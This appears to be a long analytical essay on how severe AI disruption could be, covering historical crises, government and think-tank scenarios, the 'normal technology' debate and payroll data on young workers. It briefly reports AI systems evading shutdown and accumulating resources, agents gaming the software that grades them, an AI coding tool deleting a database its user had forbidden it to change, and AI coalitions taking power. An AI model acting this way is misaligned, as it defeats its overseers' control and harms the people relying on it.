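Sienicki and Sienicki keep these quantities apart with a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome once that has happened. Then

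probability of a permanent outcome = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

where *r* is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of influence. If *p* were 10%, *Q* 90% and *r* 2%, the total would be 1% + 2% = 3%. These figures are invented, but they show that two people could agree completely about the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about the chance of a hard disruption.

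Cause is easier to separate from severity, at least in principle. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies its crisis scenarios along six axes, including whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the person using the AI was authorized to, and whether a human approved the decisive action. Chin describes catastrophic risks by seven dimensions, including whether the AI fails at something people want or succeeds at something they don't want. Neither set includes a measure of how bad the outcome is.

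This omission is sensible because the same outcome can have many causes. A saboteur, a software fault or a utility that skimped on testing to keep up with its rivals could each black out the same cities for a week, and the disruption would be in the same class each time. Kilian and colleagues' participants gave fairly similar impact scores to misuse (71), technical failure (68) and structural risks (58), which arise from the way AI interacts with society.

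The AI's capability is also a poor guide to severity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, had an impact score of 74. Below that level, scores did not rise steadily with capability. Low-capability AI scored 41, moderate-capability AI 47, and an "ecology" of many interacting AI agents only 32. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI progress reaches the same limit in two scenarios, but one ends in wide access and trust and the other in cyberattacks and a backlash.

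### Four historical cases

The following events had little to do with AI, but they show what the tests can and cannot be used to decide. The figures are rounded, and the death tolls are estimates.

| Event | Reach | Function | Power afterwards | Reversal | Class for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Most economies; 10% unemployment in the United States at the peak | Banks failed, but payments continued | Largely unchanged | World output grew again in 2010 | Soft |
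| Covid-19 | Nearly every country; 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | States intact, many health systems overwhelmed | Largely unchanged | World output grew again in 2021 | Moderate, near the lower edge |
| Collapse of the Soviet Union | 290 million people directly | The Soviet state ceased to exist | Fifteen states; one remaining superpower | No return to the union, but other courses open | Moderate |
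| Second World War | Most of the world; 60 to 80 million deaths | Many states conquered or in ruins | Two superpowers; European empires in decline | Decades of rebuilding | Moderate, near the upper edge |

The financial crisis is the simplest case, because the tests largely give the same result. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes, and the US Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The rescue was unusual, but elected legislators voted for it and existing agencies carried it out. World output shrank slightly in 2009 and grew by more than 4% the next year.

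The tests give conflicting results for Covid-19. Hardly any government fell because of the pandemic, and world output shrank by about 3% in 2020 but grew by about 6% in 2021, so it was a soft disruption by the power test and the reversal test. But the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in two years, or about 0.2% of humanity. Keeping people alive is one of the main tasks of a modern state, and no later policy could undo that failure. The pandemic therefore belongs in the moderate class, although someone who puts more weight on the survival of states could reasonably disagree.

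The Soviet collapse has the opposite pattern, with few deaths at first and an enormous shift of power. Three men died in Moscow resisting the failed coup of August 1991. By the end of the year, a nuclear superpower had dissolved, leaving about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, which later gave them up. The wars that followed in Tajikistan, Chechnya and the Caucasus killed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people in the 1990s, far fewer than the world wars. But war deaths are an incomplete measure of the harm, since Russian output also fell by about 40% by 1998, and the life expectancy of Russian men fell by nearly six years between 1991 and 1994.

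The collapse was also irreversible in one sense, since nobody could have restored the union. It was still not a hard disruption, because the people of the successor states could choose new governments, alliances and economic policies, and several states did so more than once.

The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, about fifteen times the share that died in the first two years of Covid-19. The two events can belong to the same class only because the class is very wide. Reporting the label without the four answers behind it would be misleading.

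Baum and Barrett object to treating the world wars as minor just because they hardly show on a graph of world population. They argue that we should compare the actual world with the one that would have existed without the wars, and that even a small loss becomes very large if it lasts forever. They consider using the term "permanent catastrophe" for any event that permanently lowers humanity's total well-being, which could in principle be a single death. This definition is consistent, but it would make the hard class useless because almost any tragedy might qualify. Hard disruption must therefore be worldwide and vast as well as permanent.

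### When the tests conflict

The historical cases suggest an order of priority.

1. If there has been a worldwide loss of life or of human control, and people have no realistic way back, the disruption is hard. It makes no difference how well institutions work or how few people died.
2. If people do have a way back, the disruption is moderate when institutions could not absorb the damage, or when power has moved beyond ordinary correction. Either is enough.
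3. Otherwise it is soft, however many people it affects.

Suppose a small group uses AI to govern the whole world. It kills nobody, society functions very well and incomes rise. This is still at least moderate disruption, because power has moved to the group. The disruption is hard if people could never remove the group.

Permanence is difficult to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse might last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that failing to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Nor does a low estimated chance of recovery. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent needs to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

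The Moscow coup illustrates what such an explanation might include. It failed partly because soldiers refused to attack the Russian parliament. If the rulers of the imagined world state had an army of autonomous weapons, this way of removing them would be gone. The explanation would still have to cover other ways, such as a split among the rulers or a failure of the weapons. However, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that well-managed advanced AI might let people undo changes that once seemed practically irreversible. Calling a disruption hard while people are still alive is therefore always partly a judgement about what they could do later, and it deserves more doubt than the other two labels.

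Past disasters are no guide to this judgement because none of them was a hard disruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that societies have often escaped technological traps through self-correcting mechanisms, but warns against survivorship bias. Everyone who studies past disasters lives in a world that recovered from them. The same mechanisms might not work against AI that is more intelligent than the people trying to correct it.

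The order of priority does not rank outcomes within the hard class. A permanent AI dictatorship and human extinction both belong to that class because neither can be reversed, but a person can accept this and still strongly prefer one to the other. The philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued over a similar question during the Cold War, when they debated whether it would be "better red than dead", meaning better to let the other side win than to let a nuclear war end humanity.

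### Objections to three classes

One objection is that severity is continuous, with no natural gap between a disruption that institutions only just absorb and one that they narrowly fail to absorb. Covid-19 shows how much the classification can depend on judgement near a boundary between categories. Chin argues for describing AI risks by several dimensions instead of fixed categories, because the technology changes too quickly for categories to keep up.

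The four answers preserve the dimensions, and they should accompany the label wherever the case is close. Chin's own precedents, which include psychiatric diagnosis, combine categories with dimensions. The two lines are also worth keeping because they mark changes in what people can do, and the available responses may run out quite suddenly even if severity rises smoothly. A government can plan to correct a soft disruption after it begins. For a moderate one, it also needs reserves and plans for rebuilding. Only prevention helps against a hard one.

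A more political objection is that a scheme built around institutions favours the people who benefit from them. Many Estonians and Lithuanians remember the end of the Soviet Union as a liberation, and many former colonial subjects remember the end of the European empires after 1945 the same way. Yet the scheme classifies these changes as "disruption", and would have counted a reformed and durable Soviet Union as a success in terms of function.

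The terms "soft" and "moderate" describe how deep a change goes and do not imply that it is bad. Only hard disruption includes a loss in its definition. Baum and Handoh's definition differs because it covers only undesirable changes.

The objection has more force against the function test. A dictatorship that used AI to identify and arrest every protester would absorb the disruption very efficiently. Under the power test, the change is moderate even though every ministry is open, if the new surveillance gives the rulers an advantage over their citizens that ordinary means cannot correct. But this works only if "who holds power" covers the balance between rulers and the ruled as well as the balance between states. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge a similar gap in their concept of human agency, which leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Humans could therefore count as remaining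 in charge when very few of them hold power.

A disruption that is soft for the world can also ruin one country. The 2008 financial crisis and the debt crisis that followed cost Greece about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment there rose above 27%. New Zealand, by contrast, had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, a moderate disruption for the world. Every label should therefore state its scope. The crisis that began in 2008 was soft for the world but, judged by the damage alone, arguably moderate for Greece. A hard disruption has no national version because the definition requires a worldwide loss. This is open to the same objection as Bostrom's classification of genocide as a local harm, so a national assessment should explicitly record the permanent destruction of a people rather than rely on the global label.

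Soft disruption falls below most thresholds for a global catastrophe, so it may seem out of place in a classification of catastrophic scenarios. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude comparable harms from their own scheme. For example, they leave out racial and gender bias in computer vision because people have made progress against these biases and can therefore reverse them significantly.

Excluding soft disruption would make it harder to notice when a disruption was no longer soft. If unemployment insurance can handle the first job losses from AI, officials still need to know which signs would show that the disruption had become more severe, such as insolvent insurance funds or governments that could no longer raise enough tax. They could not use a scheme that began at the catastrophe threshold until the disruption had reached it. Martin gives a related reason for considering likely but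 less catastrophic scenarios: they can make existential risks more probable or more severe.

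## Soft disruption, which existing institutions absorb

Disruption from AI is most likely to stay soft when organisations adopt AI slowly, jobs change faster than they disappear, safeguards contain most misuse, and laws and markets adjust to the rest.

Slow adoption helps because employers can make much of the adjustment through ordinary turnover. If careers last 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year, so employers could shrink an occupation by a quarter in a decade without dismissing anybody. Existing workers would have time to learn the new tools, and colleges would have time to change their courses. Most of the harm would fall on young people who would otherwise have found jobs there.

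Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI rarely takes over all of them at once. An accountant whose software reconciles the books may spend more time advising clients. Misuse of AI is also a soft disruption if safeguards keep the damage within what companies, insurers and the police can handle, even if some frauds and cyberattacks succeed. These conditions can fail independently, so a disruption may be soft for the labour market but not for security.

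### Three British scenarios for 2030

Three of the five scenarios from the Government Office for Science come closest to soft disruption. The table gives their scores on a scale of 1 to 5. A high security score means that AI systems mostly act as intended and misuse does limited damage. A high displacement score means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Global cooperation |
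|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow Burn" | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "Augmented Growth" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| "Open Frontier" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all software but remains poor at open-ended work. AI company valuations fall in 2028. Credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, which slows British growth without causing a recession. Job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, and some employers reduce hiring instead of laying people off. Workers who change careers often take large pay cuts.

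Politics suffers more than the economy. Populist parties campaign against AI, and hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online before elections, which weakens trust in the results. Armed forces rely on AI, particularly for drone warfare, but humans still authorize most of its uses. States often attack each other's computer systems, but AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, which keeps the attacks from escalating.

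"Augmented Growth" is also soft, although its AI is much more capable and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, wages rise, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. Dangerous incidents have persuaded allied governments to agree on safety standards and to require human involvement in most military uses of AI. These governments can't easily verify compliance and suspect some countries of cheating.

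In this scenario, many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails, so a long outage would do more damage than in "Slow Burn". The Government Office for Science also warns that the legal and social limits on automation may not last, in which case substantial unemployment could follow in the 2030s.

"Open Frontier" is harder to classify. Companies in technology, finance and professional services dismiss junior staff and some middle managers, but most find other work, usually at lower pay. Productivity rises considerably. The scenario is soft if judged only by its labour market.

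Its politics and security are much worse. The world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, and China sets the technical standards in most regions outside the United States and Europe. Cyberattacks often disrupt critical infrastructure, and a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. Militaries now select targets in seconds instead of hours. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

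The scenario does not specify how long the outages last or whether dependent countries could change suppliers. If essential services recover quickly and governments can switch to another provider, the disruption is still soft, though severe. For a country that can no longer defy its supplier in practice, the disruption is moderate.

### Slower progress without milder disruption

AI can do nearly the same things in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but the two scenarios differ mainly in who has access to it. In "Open Frontier", the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, almost match the best closed ones. Businesses can adapt them cheaply, but criminals can also remove their safeguards, and no company can recall a model that people have already copied.

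A slowdown among the leading developers may give their rivals time to catch up, which would spread dangerous abilities to more people. It also gives institutions longer to prepare, but the disruption will be milder only if they use that time.

In the plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. Investment dries up. FrontierAI, a fictional market leader, then gambles on a training run with five times more computation than any public model has used.

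In the ending "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest improvements. AI shares collapse, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. But existing tools stay cheap and useful, and most people have time to adapt to them. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, large organisations improve their defences against cybercrime, and investors cautiously return during 2028.

In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival, OmniAI, soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability, with protections meant to prevent retraining for harmful purposes. Within months, a research group breaks the protections without weakening the model. Hackers use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. After a breach of thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected infrastructure, causing billions in collateral damage.

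In response, NATO expands its cyber defence centre, the European Union gives its cybersecurity agency emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models above a certain size. This is probably still a soft disruption, because existing institutions contain the attacks with new laws and larger agencies. But they can't retrieve the model, and small businesses have to keep paying for protection.

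The AI in the worse ending is also more capable, which makes the comparison less clear than it seems. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" better illustrate how access can matter more than capability. The plateau scenario's timeline is also outdated. In it, progress levels off by late 2026, but the Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 that capabilities had advanced dramatically since 2023.

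### The argument for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow absorption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread much as other powerful technologies have, and they think people should govern it in much the same way. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word does not imply that AI will have small effects.

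#### Deployment takes time

Their main premise is that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divides the process into four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption and wider adaptation. His examples for the first three are language models, an AI code editor and individuals who build simple apps with AI. Delays can occur at every stage. Prospect describes two of their examples. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads.

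Critics reply that competition for profit and between the United States and China will speed up adoption and overcome such delays, as dkalish summarises in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. As some evidence for this, the Government Office for Science reports that the number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that diffusion depends on how much people use AI and what for, not just on whether they have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024.

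These are better measures than user counts, but they also show that a barrier to adoption can disappear quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That supports their view that products matter more than capability, but it also suggests that some of the delay came from a confusing menu, which a company can fix much faster than a hospital can change its procedures.

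#### The bottlenecks are outside the AI

Another premise is that AI cannot remove the main obstacles by improving its own design. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. In legal services, AI may help both sides produce more work against each other, with little benefit to society.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a central point of disagreement is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this process could bring change too fast for institutions that rely on deliberation and trial and error.

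Narayanan and Kapoor respond that self-improvement would leave the external bottlenecks in place. In 2025 they also thought that AI developers were nowhere close to achieving it, but new research could overturn that claim much more easily than the first. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Forethought's objection is strong because it applies even if the bottlenecks remain. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law slows AI if companies need its permission, but otherwise the delay leaves the public unprotected. Slow institutions therefore make a soft disruption more likely only if AI deployment has to wait for them.

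#### Human ability can keep improving

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few practical tasks at which AI can surpass people by as much as it has in chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their view, expert teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

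Alexander objects that evolution did not select people for success in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, because human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, as well as biology.

This reply makes the premise more plausible but harder to test. If experts improve by relying on AI, their success may show only that people benefit from supervising it. A fair test would compare AI alone with a team using simple tools, as the original prediction specified, and check whether the team adds anything to what the AI can do.

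#### Capability is not power

The last premise is that a more capable AI does not necessarily gain more power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's prediction that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and that working with and controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. dkalish describes the opposing view, that greater capability more or less inevitably brings greater power, so safety depends on the AI itself.

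Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. That seems too confident, because control may be technically easy and still fail when people find it inconvenient. The coding system that deleted a database after its user had forbidden any changes was doing an ordinary task. A simple restriction on its access would have prevented the loss, but nobody had imposed one.

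According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be accurate enough to impress a buyer, but its failures can still make it unsuitable for running payroll.

#### Normal does not mean soft

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

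Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that the effects may be unpredictable, so they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to respond to harm that nobody foresaw. Many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, for example, but most of them did not expect the spread of AI companions or reports of "AI psychosis".

Their argument supports a gradual disruption more than a soft one. A normal technology can still put people out of work faster than they find new jobs, or give one country a lasting military advantage. As they point out, the economic and safety arguments are largely independent, so someone could expect companies to adopt AI slowly and still worry about losing control of it.

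### The evidence from payrolls

If AI is mainly changing jobs and reducing recruitment, total employment should stay steady while beginners struggle to find work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find roughly this pattern in the United States. They use records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month.

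They sort occupations into five groups according to how much of the work language models could help with or take over. They compare employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and about 6% in the whole sample, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

Young workers fared much worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

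The cause was reduced hiring. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and among young workers these departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

#### Rival explanations

Employers may have hired fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, the pandemic disrupted education, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the "Canaries" diagnosis flawed and doubt that the figures are an early sign of disruption by AI.

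Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The next table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed occupations. It uses a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
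| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result, and neither does removing computer occupations or technology firms. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

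Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But exposed occupations employ many graduates because they depend on knowledge taught in schools and textbooks, the kind language models reproduce best, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of disrupted schooling. The true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 18 points if AI is the main cause, and lower if it is not.

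The timing is also ambiguous. The most exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost 30 points, of which the first 13 only reversed that gain. The other 17 took them well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, and the decline continued after interest rates began to fall.

How people use AI provides better evidence that it plays some part in the fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps the worker. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

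It is less clear that the numbers apply to the whole country. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, and the margin of error for the smaller estimate includes zero. Other public sources, such as the Census Bureau's survey of firms, either lack enough detail about workers or are too imprecise to settle the question.

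Other research is mixed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis found in data up to 2024 that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers after ChatGPT appeared, though some of that trend may have begun earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports similar declines in hiring among exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022.

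Together, the studies support classifying the disruption so far as soft, though the harm falls very unevenly. They do not show that institutions are absorbing that harm well. American unemployment insurance generally requires previous earnings, so it does little for a graduate who never gets a first job. Retraining may not help much either if employers in the new field also want experience.

### When a disruption is no longer soft

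High unemployment alone would not show that an AI disruption had become moderate. Unemployment in the United States eventually recovered after the 2008 financial crisis, though it took more than six years to fall from its peak to below 5%. A rate that stayed at 7% for years despite retraining, public spending and lower interest rates would be a worse sign than a brief rise to 10%. Officials would also need to watch the share of people in work, because the unemployment rate leaves out those who have given up looking.

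What happens to people after they lose their jobs matters more than how many jobs disappear. In "Transformation Economy", the Government Office for Science's scenario of mass displacement, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, compared with most in "Open Frontier".

Employment is only one of the areas to watch.

| Area | Still soft | No longer soft |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers hire fewer beginners, and displaced workers find other work | Unemployment stays high whatever governments try |
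| Cyberattacks | Attacks are frequent, but services soon recover | Essential services stay down longer than emergency plans allow |
| Control of AI | People can still overrule systems and shut them off | Organisations can't operate without systems they no longer understand or control |
| Foreign suppliers | Governments can change provider at a reasonable cost | A supplier or its government can dictate policy by threatening to cut off access |

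One bad month would not be enough for any of these. A hospital network might go offline for two weeks after an attack and then recover fully, whereas repeated failures in several countries would suggest that the defences no longer work.

The most useful test of lasting harm to young workers is whether they catch up. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were in their late twenties by June 2026. If employers only delayed hiring them, the shortfall should fade as they get older. In the main ADP sample, employment growth for workers aged 26 to 30 was 7.4 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the smaller sample going back to 2018, the gap was 4.8 points and could be due to chance. If the gap in this age group grows over the next few years, that would suggest that missing out on first jobs did lasting damage.

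## Moderate disruption, which rearranges power and wealth

AI could cause a moderate disruption by shifting power between states, by shifting power or income within a state, or by helping someone carry out an attack too large for normal recovery. People can still change course in each case, but they would need quite different things to do so.

### Eight futures for the balance of power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, assumes that AGI is possible and transformative and considers who would gain power from it.

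They build eight scenarios by combining two variables. One is centralisation, meaning whether a single actor leads development or several race closely. The other is the geopolitical outcome, which has four possible values.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
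| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The cost of building AGI has a large effect on how centralised power becomes. If AGI needs enormous data centres, only a few companies and states can build it, and export controls on chips can reduce their number further. If AGI becomes cheap, or if thieves copy the leading models, many actors will have it and no government can easily dominate.

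Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which both the United States and its adversaries gain relative to the rest of the world. They did not give it a column because such gains usually favour one side. That choice is reasonable for American policymakers, but for Britain, Canada or Brazil, two superpowers pulling ahead of everyone else might be the most important shift.

Pavel and colleagues based the scenarios on published research and 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and chose them for their impact rather than their probability. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, notes that comparatively little rigorous research has examined how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

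#### The New '90s

In this scenario, AI is much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at fixing them. The US government decides that widespread access would be too dangerous and takes direct control of development, in close partnership with American companies. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it. The delay might come from export controls that keep China short of chips, tight security at American laboratories, or a failure to find another technical approach. American AGI speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, which makes the United States richer and its military stronger.

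The name refers to the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival. Most countries could then buy American computers and use them largely as they liked. But in this scenario, the US government decides who can use the most advanced AGI and how to share its benefits, so other countries would have much less independence than they had in the 1990s.

The scenario also requires the United States to rely far less on other countries than it does now. Pavel and colleagues point out that the country does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone, and that Taiwan dominates advanced chip manufacturing. An American lead that depended on Taiwanese factories would be much easier to reverse.

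#### Cold War 2

In one scenario, the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, although each tries to deny the other research and chips. This counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military advantage. AGI remains so expensive that other countries can't compete at the top, and each power tries to lock them into its own systems.

Autonomous drones, ships and submarines make it more likely that a misjudgement around Taiwan or in the South China Sea will start a war. Neither the United States nor China wants to slow AI development for safety, because the other might get ahead. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater openness about AGI development and "Track Two" diplomacy, in which experts outside government talk to each other when officials cannot.

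A smaller country may have more bargaining power in this scenario than in "The New '90s", because it has two possible suppliers and can threaten to switch. But it also faces a greater risk of war and of accidents with poorly tested systems.

#### The Corked Bottle

A large AI malfunction, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign but evade the treaty, though it still slows them considerably. Because verification is patchy, each looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as an unexpected scientific breakthrough or a burst of economic growth.

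Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating but both would prefer that neither did. In this example with invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is for country A and the second is for country B.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore cheats no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both complied.

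Suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability *q*, and that the other country then resumes its own programme, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a compliant rival is now worth

5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*

This is less than 3 if *q* is above 50%, so A should comply if it trusts B. But if A expects B to cheat, complying is worth *q*, which is less than 1 unless the inspectors catch every violation. Good inspection therefore makes a stable treaty possible but does not guarantee it, because two suspicious governments might still cheat even when the inspectors are fairly competent.

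Fear of the technology could also help. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a game-theoretic model of the race, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, if the danger of an accident reduced the value of cheating alone from 5 to 2, neither country would want to cheat on a compliant rival, even without inspectors.

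### Which of the eight are moderate

All eight scenarios affect most of the world, so the tests of function, power and reversal decide the class.

| Scenario | Function | Power afterwards | Reversal | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Short disruption, then recovery | The United States and its allies extend their lead | Rivals have AGI and might catch up | Soft |
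| Cold War 2 | States intact | The United States loses its advantage over China | Possible through diplomacy or further competition | Moderate |
| The Wild Frontier | States overstretched | Moves from states to companies, criminals and others | Possible, but nobody can recall the models | Moderate, near the upper edge |
| The Corked Bottle | States intact | Largely unchanged | Possible | Soft but unstable |
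| The New '90s | States intact | The United States controls access to the best AGI | Possible while others can still develop their own | Moderate |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Strong in China, strained in the United States | China and governments that buy its surveillance systems | Possible but difficult | Moderate |
| The AGI Coup | Unclear | A coalition of AI systems | People cannot switch the systems off | Hard |
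| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Depends on the war | Depends on the war | Depends on the war | Undecided |

Four of the eight scenarios are therefore moderate. "Multilateral Coalition" would also be moderate if the American lead grew until rivals had no ordinary way to close it. "The Corked Bottle" is soft because a treaty is an ordinary tool of government and nobody has gained a decisive advantage, but the accident that led to the treaty might itself have been a moderate disruption.

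In "Mushroom Cloud Computing," China fears that it will fall permanently behind and considers military action over Taiwan. The scenario has no severity class because Pavel and colleagues do not describe how the conflict ends.

Classifying scenarios by their effect on American power can also obscure how severe they are. "The New '90s" and "Multilateral Coalition" appear in the same column because the United States gains in both. But for everyone else, dealing with the United States as a partner with a lead is very different from depending on it as a monopoly supplier.

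### What Canadian officials considered

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, reports on the workshop. The Centre hosted it with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

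The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). Of the 30 combinations, they prepared five for discussion:

- In "AI Stall", systems barely improve after 2026. Growth pays for retraining and income support, so the economic disruption is soft.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls short of AGI, but countries and companies that adopt it quickly leap ahead of those that do not. This is probably moderate.
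- In "Hypercompetition", at least two companies or governments control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. The outcome could be a stable balance or a catastrophic war.
- In "Hyperpower", only one does. Whether this is moderate or hard depends on whether anyone can later remove or restrain the controller.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, and the disruption is hard.

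Cass-Beggs and da Mota find that a country may fall behind economically and militarily if it adopts too little AI, but adopting too much may leave it dependent on systems that fail together, and its people may gradually lose their role in important decisions. Even a government that knew the right amount might be unable to stick to it, because its competitors would be under the same pressure to go further. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that countries may have to agree on limits.

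They mainly recommend that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance of this would justify preparing because the consequences would be so large. That argument supports making plans, but it does not establish how much a government should spend on them compared with its other risks.

The organisers wrote the scenarios before the meeting and deliberately favoured extreme ones, so the participants did not arrive at these five futures independently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely in the near term, but they included "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower" because some companies and policymakers are aiming for such control.

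### How a country could catch up

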